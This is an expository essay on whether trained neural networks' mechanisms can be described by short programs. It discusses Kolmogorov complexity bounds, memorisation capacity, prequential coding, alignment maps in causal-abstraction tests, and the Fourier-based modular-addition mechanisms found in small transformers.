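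The argument also works for many languages at once. If 2^50 languages (about a million billion) are fixed in advance, the probability that any of them has a program shorter than 9,900 bits for the labels is less than 2^50 / 2^100, or about one in a million billion. The labels are then almost certainly irreducible relative to all of these languages, which a failed search in one language could never show.

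Suppose a network learns all 10,000 labels. Any program that gives the network's answers on those images also produces the labels when it runs on the images in order. The images don't add to the program's length, because the researcher had them before tossing the coin and can treat them as part of the language. So, with the same very high probability, no program below 9,900 bits reproduces the network's behaviour on the 10,000 images. This is the loosest of the three targets, so neither the network's complete function nor its weights can have a much shorter program.

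If the program may get some labels wrong, it can be shorter. A fixed list of answers is within a fraction e of errors of at most 2^(N·H(e)) lists of N labels, where e is at most one half and H is the entropy function. The bound becomes

```
n ≥ N × (1 − H(e)) − 100
H(e) = −e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)
```

where n is the length of the program. For 10,000 labels, a program that gets 1% of them wrong still needs at least 9,092 bits. At 10% errors, the bound falls to about 5,210 bits, and at 25%, to about 1,790. When half the answers may be wrong, no bound remains, because a program that always answers 0 does about that well.

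None of this conflicts with Chaitin's theorem. The counting argument proves that very few lists have short programs, but it doesn't prove that the researcher's list lacks one. The researcher believes it lacks one because the labels came from flips of a fair coin, and the coin's fairness is a fact about the physical world that no formal theory of numbers contains. Someone who received the same list without its history couldn't prove anything comparable about it.

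How the labels were made matters in practice because most experiments with "random" labels generate them with software, from a seed that is often only 32 bits long. The generator's code, the seed and the number of labels then form a short program for the whole list, however random it looks. A network that memorises such labels therefore has a short program for its behaviour on them. The guarantee from counting requires labels from a physical source of randomness, such as electronic noise.

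### How much trained networks memorise

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much random data a transformer can hold. They trained networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters to predict sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so one sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A code based on the network's predictions uses fewer bits for tokens to which the network assigns higher probability. The number of bits memorised is the size of the dataset minus its size in this code.

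As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and only 3.83 at 32-bit precision. These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the best weights.

This way of measuring memorisation leads directly to a bound on program length. Anyone with a program that makes the same predictions as the network could combine it with the leftover code to reconstruct the dataset. If the dataset came from a truly random source, the program must therefore be at least about as long as the number of bits memorised. One network of 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, while its weights took up about 110 million bits. Its shortest program would be at least 25 million bits long, so no description language fixed in advance could make it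 much more than four times shorter than the weight file. (Morris and colleagues drew their data using seeds, so strictly speaking the bound applies to the same network trained on physically random data.)

Other measurements are similar in size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work as a range of two to four bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could recall a whole set of random facts of the form "subject, relation, object". For their six largest datasets, the smallest networks held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

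The main result of Basareh and colleagues, that the number of facts a network can hold grows exponentially with its width, may seem to contradict these figures. Width is the length of the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. The largest dataset in the study had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Each fact's object is one of 16,640 possibilities, so specifying it takes about 14 bits, and specifying all of them takes about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that learned all the facts had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which stores one vector for each entity and relation.

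But 4,617 numbers of 32 bits each hold at most 147,744 bits, so by the counting argument they couldn't contain the facts. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which had about 316,000 more parameters. Basareh and colleagues report a result from *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) that a transformer can, in theory, memorise N labels with roughly √N parameters. By the same arithmetic, memorising a million binary labels with about a thousand parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, would require each parameter to store about a thousand bits.

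Basareh and colleagues also tested facts with some structure. In one dataset, every relation was symmetric: if A was a sibling of B, B was a sibling of A. Networks could learn these facts with smaller vectors than they needed for random ones, but only when the researchers tuned many training settings. When they tuned just the learning rate and batch size, symmetric facts seemed to need vectors as large as random facts did. So if a network has to be as large for structured data as for random data, the reason may only be poor training.

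Multiplying a commercial language model's parameter count by 3.6 estimates its capacity but doesn't give a lower bound on its program length, because the model may use much of that capacity for patterns that have a shorter description. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary text memorised individual samples until they ran out of capacity. With more data than they could memorise, the networks began to learn general patterns and memorised less about individual samples.

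Real facts also differ from coin tosses in that they don't come from a known random process. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* calls it vastly improbable that anyone would find a 40-bit program that prints the exact text of *Romeo and Juliet*. Few would disagree, but Shakespeare didn't choose his words at random, so the judgement rests on an estimate of how freely the text could have varied. Lillicrap and Kording's megabyte of knowledge about language needs a similar estimate. Even if that estimate were wrong by a large factor, the knowledge would still be far too large for a one-page program.

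### Stored facts and the procedure that finds them

The counting bound applies to a mechanism as a whole, but the mechanism may combine a large store of facts with a simple way of consulting it:

```
K(mechanism) ≤ K(lookup procedure) + K(stored facts) + a small constant
```

For the network with 10,000 coin-toss labels, a programmer could write a table of labels and a line of code that finds the right entry. The table takes 10,000 bits and the code perhaps a few hundred. Nearly all of the program is incompressible, but a reader could understand the code in a minute. The real network might use a much more complicated procedure, but counting can't establish whether it does.

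Some evidence suggests that language models retrieve facts in an orderly way. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied prompts that name a subject and a relation and leave the model to supply the answer. They blocked attention between chosen positions in the text to trace how information for the answer travelled. Information from the relation words reached the position where the model predicts the answer first, followed by information about the subject. This outline of the procedure fits in a sentence, however many facts the model stores.

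The details are much harder to work out. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain neuron by neuron how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the task to about 1,500 athletes and three sports, and isolated five consecutive layers that do the lookup with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. They still couldn't explain how the neurons in those layers turn a name into a sport, and they regard the ambitious version of the project as mostly a failure.

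The team lacked an account of how the network finds the right entry. The amount of stored information can't explain their failure. Choosing one of three sports takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a list of 1,500 athletes' sports in a fixed order takes at most about 2,400 bits and would fit in 300 bytes. The five layers contain far more than that, although they also do many other things.

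In a later post, the Google DeepMind team asked what kinds of explanation are possible when a network has purely memorised its answers. If nothing about a name predicts the sport, there may be no meaningful intermediate concept for a neuron to represent. A network can also arrange the same facts in its weights in very many ways, and training won't necessarily produce a tidy one. The arrangement might then take many bits to describe, even though the facts don't. This hypothesis is reasonable, but so far the evidence for it is one skilled team's failed search. The counting argument doesn't support it, because the lower bound it gives, about 2,400 bits at most, applies only to the facts and not to their arrangement.

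### Two claimed limits on explanation

Some papers use Kolmogorov complexity to derive general limits on how well anyone can explain an AI system. Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines an explanation as a function g that approximates the system's function f, and measures how simple g is by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(g). The central result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that g differs from f on at least one input whenever K(g) is sufficiently far below K(f).

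The theorem follows directly from the definition of K(f). If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be no larger than K(g). The theorem holds whether K(f) is large or small. For a network that computes parity, K(f) is tiny, and `sum(x)%2` is a perfect explanation far shorter than the weights. Rao concludes that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly. That is true only if "the model itself" means its shortest program, which nobody knows for a trained network. Also, a simpler g must differ from f somewhere, but possibly on only one input among billions.

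Rao also has a theorem that does establish high complexity, because it assumes a function chosen at random. The function takes n bits and returns one, so its complete table has 2^n entries. According to the theorem, for almost every such function, every explanation up to nearly 2^n bits long is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. That length is too high, because an explanation that stores 60% of the table and answers 0 everywhere else is wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of inputs. The proof multiplies the number of short programs by the probability that any one of them does well, and that product is small only for programs up to about 18% of the length of the table. With that correction, the theorem is a version of the counting argument, and it applies to a trained network only if the network has memorised something random.

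Another of Rao's lower bounds covers functions whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, but it fails for some of them. It sets a minimum error for explanations of a given length for every such function, and this minimum shrinks more slowly with length when the input has more dimensions. A function that always returns zero satisfies the condition, yet it has a very short explanation with no error. The proof assumes that the output changes at the highest rate allowed. At most, such a bound could hold for the most complicated functions in the class, and we can't use the theorem to determine whether a given network is one of them.

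Rao also concludes that no set of regulations can secure unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error at once. A counting argument does show that if capabilities are unrestricted, some possible system will be too complex to explain. But a regulator assessing a particular system would still need to know whether that system is too complex to explain.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the system's performance. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y when given the input x, and let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system assigns to y. Up to small terms, their theorem is

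```
average of −log2 Q(y|x)  +  average explanation length in bits
        ≥  average of C(y|x)
```

The first term, a standard measure of performance, is small when the system gives the correct output a high probability. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can calculate the system's probabilities from it to any precision. The explanation and a code for y based on those probabilities together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. If the correct outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, the explanation must therefore be long.

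Unlike Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, this result can imply that an explanation must be long, provided that the average of C(y|x) is large. Suzuki and Wang assume that this average is large for tasks such as writing text, though they acknowledge that there is little hope of ever computing it. They believe it is large because nobody could make a computer write good text before large language models. They present this as a hypothesis, which is fair, but like Hinton's remark about pedestrians, it rests on a history of failed attempts.

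The theorem is also weaker than its title suggests, because C(y|x) is the complexity of a single output. A program can always print y, so C(y|x) is at most slightly more than the length of y. For a classifier that answers yes or no, that is about one bit, so the theorem puts essentially no limit on how short the explanation can be. For a chatbot that writes answers of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, the theorem can't show that an explanation needs more than about 8,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's weights are a completely faithful explanation of it. The weights of a model with seven billion parameters, at eight bits each, take up 56 billion bits, which by their figures would take a person about 14 years to read without a break.

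A larger bound is possible if x stands for many questions and y for all their answers. For the network that memorised 10,000 coin-toss labels, let x be all the images and y all the labels. The network predicts y perfectly, so the first term is zero, and C(y|x) is almost certainly at least 9,900 bits. Any completely faithful explanation of the network must then be at least about that long, which is the same bound that counting gave. Doing this for a chatbot would require a good estimate of how much its correct answers to thousands of different questions have in common, which nobody has.

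## Short programs that do not explain the mechanism

A short program for a large network can be easy to find and still explain nothing about how the network works. A claim about every program in every language therefore has to state which programs count. Otherwise, the claim that a mechanism is absolutely irreducible will often be false just because such a program exists, and that program will also count as a short description of the mechanism.

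### The training script

Lillicrap and Kording contrast a network's trained weights with the short code that trains it. That code, together with the training data and the random seed, completely describes the weights, because anyone who runs it with the same arithmetic in the same order gets the same weights, bit for bit.

Suppose a researcher trains a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on ARC's task of locating the second largest of ten random numbers. The network's three sets of connections have 5,500, 250,500 and 5,010 weights, counting each unit's constant term. At 32 bits each, these 261,010 weights take up about 8.35 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. The training data needs no storage, because a pseudorandom generator can draw the numbers and a few lines of code can find the right answer. A self-contained training program in C, seed included, should fit in about 4,000 bytes,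 or 32,000 bits, which is less than 1/250 of the size of the weights.

So these weights do have a program shorter than a million bits, regardless of what anyone has found inside the network. With a little extra code, the script also covers the looser targets. Yet a person could study the script closely without learning which units track the largest number. The same is true of any network trained on computer-generated examples, such as modular addition problems.

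The script doesn't always give a useful bound. ARC's 432-weight network takes only 13,824 bits, so a 32,000-bit script is longer than the weights it reproduces. If the researcher had drawn the starting weights from electronic noise instead of a seeded generator, the script would have to list them, and most of the saving would disappear. Real data is a bigger obstacle, because the script would have to include it. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At eight bits per pixel, they take 376 million bits, far more than the weights of a typical network trained on them. The script is then short only for someone who already has the images.

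### Sending a network without sending its weights

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, worked out how few bits are needed to send the digit labels when the receiver already has the images. Alice has the 60,000 images and the digit each one shows, while Bob has only the images. They agree beforehand on a network design, a training procedure and a random seed.

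Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed, and both of them train a network on those labels. Because they use the same seed, their networks are identical. Alice then uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

```
L = sum over i of  −log2 p_i(y_i)
```

where y_i is the ith label and p_i(y_i) is the probability that the current network gives it. A blind guess among ten digits costs 3.32 bits. Once the network gives the right digit a probability of 99%, a label costs about 0.0145 bits. This method is called prequential coding, and the idea behind it comes from the statistician Philip Dawid (1984).

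Listing the MNIST labels directly takes 199,000 bits. Prequential coding took 4,100 bits, using a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on new images. Blier and Ollivier report that sending the 32-bit weights of an MNIST network takes more than 8.6 million bits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, prequential coding took 45,300 bits, while a comparable network's weights took more than 428 million.

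Alice never sends any weights, but Bob can train the final network himself once he has the last label. So given the images and the training code, 4,100 bits are enough to specify a very good digit classifier exactly, though Bob still doesn't know how it recognises a seven.

Those 4,100 bits describe the labels as well as the network. To estimate the network's share, researchers subtract the number of bits the labels would take if Bob had the final network from the start. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this estimate as the area under the training loss curve and above its final level. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give two reasons why the estimate isn't rigorous. Both lengths in the subtraction are upper bounds, so their difference doesn't bound anything. And even if the implied short program exists, it may run far longer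 than the training did.

They prefer a newer method, requential coding, which has neither problem. A student network trains on artificial examples generated by a teacher network, and the code needs bits only for the difference between the two networks' predictions at each step. The older estimate is typically several times larger.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports the older estimate by proving that a closely related quantity is an upper bound on a description length for the weights. The proof measures that length relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce. The algorithm in effect serves as the description language, so weights that it readily finds get short descriptions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise treats the prequential length as information relative to a learning algorithm.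 A short length of this kind means that the network was easy to learn from the data, but the network could still be very hard to understand.

### Limits on running time

The training script is slow, so a limit on running time might exclude it. By a common rule of thumb, training a network with N weights on D examples takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it once takes about 2N. If the second-largest network trained on ten million examples, its script needs about 16 trillion operations. The finished network needs about 522,000 to answer a question, so running the script takes about as many operations as answering 30 million questions.

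Leonid Levin proposed a complexity measure that charges for time as well as length:

```
Kt(x) = min { |p| + log2 t : p outputs x within t steps }
```

Because Levin's measure adds only the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, sixteen trillion steps add only 44 bits to the 32,000-bit training script. The alternative, a program that prints the weights, is still more than eight million bits long. Levin's measure therefore favours the training script almost as strongly as plain Kolmogorov complexity does.

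Charles Bennett's logical depth measures running time separately from program length. An object's depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, among programs at most a few bits longer than the shortest. A string of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program just prints it, and a million zeros are shallow because a short loop produces them quickly. Trained weights would have a short description but take a long time to compute, and so be deep, if the training script were close in length to their shortest program and no equally short program were much faster. Establishing this requires knowing roughly how short the shortest program is, which nobody knows for a trained network.

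A hard limit on the time per answer does exclude the script. If a program may use at most ten times as many operations as the network, it gets about five million per question, which is too few for training. An ordinary loop that finds the second-largest number easily stays within the limit. But if the limit applies to the total for a billion answers, the program can first use 16 trillion operations on training, which is a small fraction of the total allowed.

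Finzi and colleagues build a time limit into their measure of structure. Let X be random data and T the number of steps allowed. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to possible data and draw samples from them within T steps, they choose the program P that minimises

```
|P|  +  average of −log2 P(X)
```

The length of the winning program, |P|, is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, shows how these measures differ from Kolmogorov complexity. The rules and training algorithm are short, so its megabytes of weights have low Kolmogorov complexity. But an observer without enough computing time to run the training can't use that description, and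 to that observer the weights can contain a lot of information.

The measure also gives a sensible result for the output of a good stream cipher. A short key generates the output, but Finzi and colleagues prove that to any polynomial-time observer it has almost maximal entropy and almost no structure. They have not proved that any data has much structure in this sense. Their existence theorem, which assumes that one-way functions exist, guarantees only that epiplexity can grow as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

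Finzi and colleagues' experiment with cellular automata shows how much their measurements depend on the observer. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a rule, given a random starting row. Rule 15 scored low on both structure and randomness. Rule 54 produced both, and the models kept improving with more compute. The models made no progress on Rule 30, so it scored as pure randomness. But a very short program can simulate Rule 30 for 48 steps with only 3,072 cell updates per example. The definition allows any program within the time limit, so all three rules should score close to zero on both structure and randomness. The measured scores differ because Finzi and colleagues could search only among neural networks, and training did not find the simulator, which makes Rule 30 another case where a search missed a short program that exists.

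### A language with the network built in

A much quicker way to get a short description is to choose the language after seeing the network. If we add to C a primitive called N that runs the second-largest network, the program for the whole mechanism is a single letter. The 8.35 million bits are now in the definition of N, so any interpreter for the new language has to contain them.

Ordinary programming routinely does something similar, so banning new primitives would exclude too much. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One uses the operation mod, which gives the remainder after division. The other has only subtraction, so it needs an inner loop that repeatedly subtracts the smaller number. Adding mod to the language shortens the program by moving that loop into the definition of mod.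 But thousands of other programs can also use mod, while the primitive N is useful in exactly one.

### A decoder that does the work

Sometimes a short program matches a network only because of how the researcher translates between the two. A researcher who thinks a network runs a certain algorithm has to say where the algorithm's variables are in the network's hidden state. The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, takes the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds a variable in the second run, and puts it into the first. If the algorithm is right, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's output would if the variable had changed. Since a variable is rarely stored in a single neuron, an alignment map converts the hidden state into new coordinates before the swap, and its inverse converts the result back afterward.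 Most researchers use linear maps, which for this purpose rotate the coordinates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if the map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that performs the task. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
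- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the correct output for the task.

Because no two inputs share a hidden state, an unrestricted map can in effect identify the input, look up the value of every variable in the algorithm, and write those values into the new coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can look up the algorithm's output and return a hidden state that leads to it. The network's own method hardly matters, because the map does the computation.

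The experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, the network gets four items and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. With linear maps, an algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately fitted the early layers of a small trained network but the third layer much less well. With nonlinear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

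The other main test used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". Only the larger models learned to do this, but nonlinear maps aligned models of every size with a simple algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights.

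Two of the results are evidence against "anything goes" in practice. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to fit the map. Accuracy also stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that only copies the first of the four items, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear maps were too small for that case, and describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting.

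The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar worry about computation in general: a rock or a wall runs any program if the translation is free enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) draws on that debate in its reply. It accepts that a network implements every algorithm for which some map passes the test, because each such map gives control over the network's output, but it denies that every implementation explains the network. People want an explanation to predict what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried. If a child solves the four-item task with shapes and faces by a general method, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, and a good account of her method would predict that. A map fitted to one set of names that fails on other names would not meet this standard.

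The reply seems right to me about what people want from an explanation, but it leaves open how different the new inputs have to be. The nonlinear maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

Limiting researchers to linear maps would not be enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", with one extra neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still combine it with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined variable between "the man" and "the woman" then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose it. The team found false variables of this kind in pretrained language models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition.

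### Counting the dictionary

The obvious repair is to charge for everything a reader would need:

```
total = dictionary + programs + corrections
```

The dictionary defines new primitives and includes any map from network states to symbols. The programs use those definitions. The corrections list the cases where a program's answer differs from the network's.

Suppose a 5,000-bit dictionary shortens the description of each mechanism in some collection from 2,000 bits to 400. Ignoring errors for the moment, the totals are:

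| Mechanisms described | Without the dictionary | With the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 bits | 5,400 bits |
| 3 | 6,000 bits | 6,200 bits |
| 4 | 8,000 bits | 6,600 bits |
| 10 | 20,000 bits | 9,000 bits |

The dictionary pays for itself at the fourth mechanism. A researcher who had studied only one would have had good reason to reject it.

Errors can change the result. If each 400-bit program gives the wrong yes-or-no answer on 100 of 10,000 inputs, listing those inputs takes about 800 more bits. If the 2,000-bit descriptions were exact, the saving per mechanism drops from 1,600 bits to 800, and the dictionary doesn't produce a net saving until the seventh mechanism.

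Under this accounting, the primitive N saves nothing, because its definition is as long as the network and nothing else uses it. Elaborate decoders also add a lot of length. In the four-item task, the nonlinear map was a ten-layer network, and the network it was supposed to interpret had three layers. The length of the map may also be informative. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm before any training, while one- and two-layer maps fitted it perfectly only as training progressed. So the dictionary needed for the algorithm became shorter as the model learned the task.

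The other two cases are harder to exclude by length. A parasite feature adds little length, because two directions in a hidden state of 1,000 numbers take only 32,000 bits at 16 bits per number. In the example with "is" and "are", the corrections would reveal it, since the model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman" in ordinary sentences. But length would not exclude a false variable that agreed with the model's ordinary outputs. Nor does it exclude the training script, which needs no special dictionary and makes no errors. Excluding the script requires a separate condition, such as the limit on time per answer.

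Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also count the length of an explanation plus the length of the corrections it needs. But they require a separate explanation for each component of the network, detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what that component does. A training script does not meet this requirement because it explains no component separately. Under this requirement, the count has two terms, the length needed to describe the components and how they connect, and the length needed to relate the components to human concepts. They regard the second term as subjective and do not try to compute it.

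### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents a practical test of counting a dictionary's length along with the length of the programs that use it. The system solves programming tasks from a few examples each and builds its own language. After finding programs for some tasks, it rewrites them in many equivalent ways to look for shared pieces. It adds a piece to its dictionary, a library of primitives, only if that reduces the total length of the library and the rewritten programs. It also trains a neural network to predict which primitives a new task will need.

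On tasks that involve lists of numbers, DreamCoder started with general operations and added about 20 of its own. It first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by getting the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which takes five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find the long version, whereas DreamCoder found the short one in less than ten minutes.

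A better language therefore makes a search more likely to find a program, and makes the programs shorter. On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Part of that gain comes from DreamCoder's neural network, but versions that could not form new primitives did worse in every domain. Someone who had tried only the starting language would have reported a failed search on nearly all of these problems.

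Ellis and colleagues also tested a rigged language, using two versions of their system that stored whole solutions as primitives. The full system, which looks for pieces that solutions share, solved the most new tasks in every domain. Adding any primitive to the library, including one that only memorises a single answer, also makes each choice among primitives longer to write down. If all primitives are equally likely, doubling a library from 20 to 40 adds one bit to every call in every program.

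None of these tasks came from inside a trained network. DreamCoder shows that a shared dictionary can save more length than it adds when tasks have parts in common. Researchers would have to build such a dictionary for an image classifier or a language model to find out whether its mechanisms have enough in common for this to happen.

### The language behind the dictionary

The dictionary's length is defined only relative to the base language, A, in which it is written. If A is universal, the dictionary, programs and corrections together form a single program in A. The smallest total over all possible dictionaries is the mechanisms' joint Kolmogorov complexity relative to A, up to a small constant. The repair therefore makes the result depend on the choice of A instead of the choice of new primitives.

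That is still an improvement. Before, anyone could make any mechanism as short as they liked without adding length elsewhere. Now a change of base language can shift the total by at most the length of an interpreter, and a researcher can choose A before looking at the network. For mechanisms as small as the four in the table, the choice matters a lot. If the 5,000-bit dictionary took 12,000 bits in another base language, it would not shorten the total until the eighth mechanism. A third base language with the definitions built in would shorten the total from the first mechanism.

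DreamCoder depended on its starting point in the same way. For the list tasks, Ellis and colleagues supplied operations such as map, which applies a function to every item in a list, so these didn't count toward the size of the library. In another experiment, they started from recursion and a few primitives from the 1959 version of the language Lisp. The system then had to build map itself, and solving 20 introductory programming tasks took about five days on 64 processors. In a third, it started with general list operations and arithmetic, and built its own vector algebra, which a physicist's language would already have included, before learning 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities.

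The length of a description depends on the code used to write it. Gauderis and colleagues call the description length of a network's components objective because it depends only on the model, but they recommend a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Their guarantee that shorter descriptions will be better explanations holds only if the code ranks structures by how hard people find them to understand. Two researchers with different expectations could apply the method correctly to the same network and disagree about which description is shorter. To settle the disagreement, they would need a reason to prefer one code that doesn't depend on their expectations, such as David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others.

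## Network mechanisms that became short in a new vocabulary

A few trained networks look like a mass of unrelated numbers until they are described in a different vocabulary, where they look like a short procedure. The new primitives were ordinary ones, such as sine and cosine, that happened to suit the mechanism, not a one-letter symbol for the whole network added just to make the program short.

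### A network that adds on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. The one they studied most closely has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units, or roughly 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. It got the rest right only after about 10,000 passes over the training data. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

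The network's behaviour always had a short program, `(a+b)%113`. What nobody knew was how the weights produce it.

The network's first table gives each number from 0 to 112 a row of 128 weights. Reading down one column gives a weight for 0, then for 1, and so on. A toy column for arithmetic modulo 12 might look like this:

```
number    0     1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8     9    10    11
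weight  1.00 -0.87  0.50  0.00 -0.50  0.87 -1.00  0.87 -0.50  0.00  0.50 -0.87
```

The weights are the values of a single wave, cos(150° × n), although they seem to jump about. The wave makes five full turns as n goes once around the dial, so its frequency is 5. A Fourier transform rewrites any column as a sum of waves like this one. For a column of 113 unrelated numbers, the sum needs every frequency, so it is no shorter than the column. In the trained network, only six frequencies had any appreciable size, so each column needs 12 numbers instead of 113, one for the sine and one for the cosine at each frequency.

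The later parts of the network use five of those frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The table that connects the 512 hidden units to the 113 possible answers has 57,856 entries. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its overall size. Each pattern needs one number per hidden unit, so 5,120 numbers can replace the 57,856 entries with that small error.

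In this vocabulary, Nanda and colleagues could write the mechanism as a procedure. For 10 + 3 modulo 12, at frequency 1, it goes as follows:

1. Place both numbers on a circle. Ten is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. Three is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle with two identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
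sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50
```

3. These are the coordinates of the point at 30°, or one o'clock. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point.
4. Do the same at other frequencies, add up the scores and choose the highest.

The last step is there because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With frequencies 1 and 5, the scores are:

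| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015.

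The network computes about 1.44 million scores, one for each pair of numbers and each possible answer. A sum of five waves, with five fitted coefficients, explains 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with this sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so most of the remaining 5% seems to be left over from training and of no use for the task. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, and removing everything else improved it. The account is less complete for individual hidden units, since a simple formula in one frequency fits 433 of the 512 well but not the other 79.

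The dictionary cost is small, since sine and cosine take little space to define and countless other programs use them.

### The vocabulary survived, but the procedure changed

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint between ten and three is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, or one o'clock. For some pairs the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, but doubling the angle turns that 180° difference into a full circle. Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the Pizza, because it works with points inside the circle, and called the one that multiplies sines and cosines the Clock.

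The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite give a weak signal, and the scores therefore contain an extra factor:

```
Clock:   cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:   |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

Here w turns numbers into angles and c is the candidate answer. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles inside a Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. A formula for the wrong procedure can explain three quarters of the variance, which is a reason to be cautious about similar figures reported without a rival formula for comparison. Some of their networks used neither procedure and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of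 circles.

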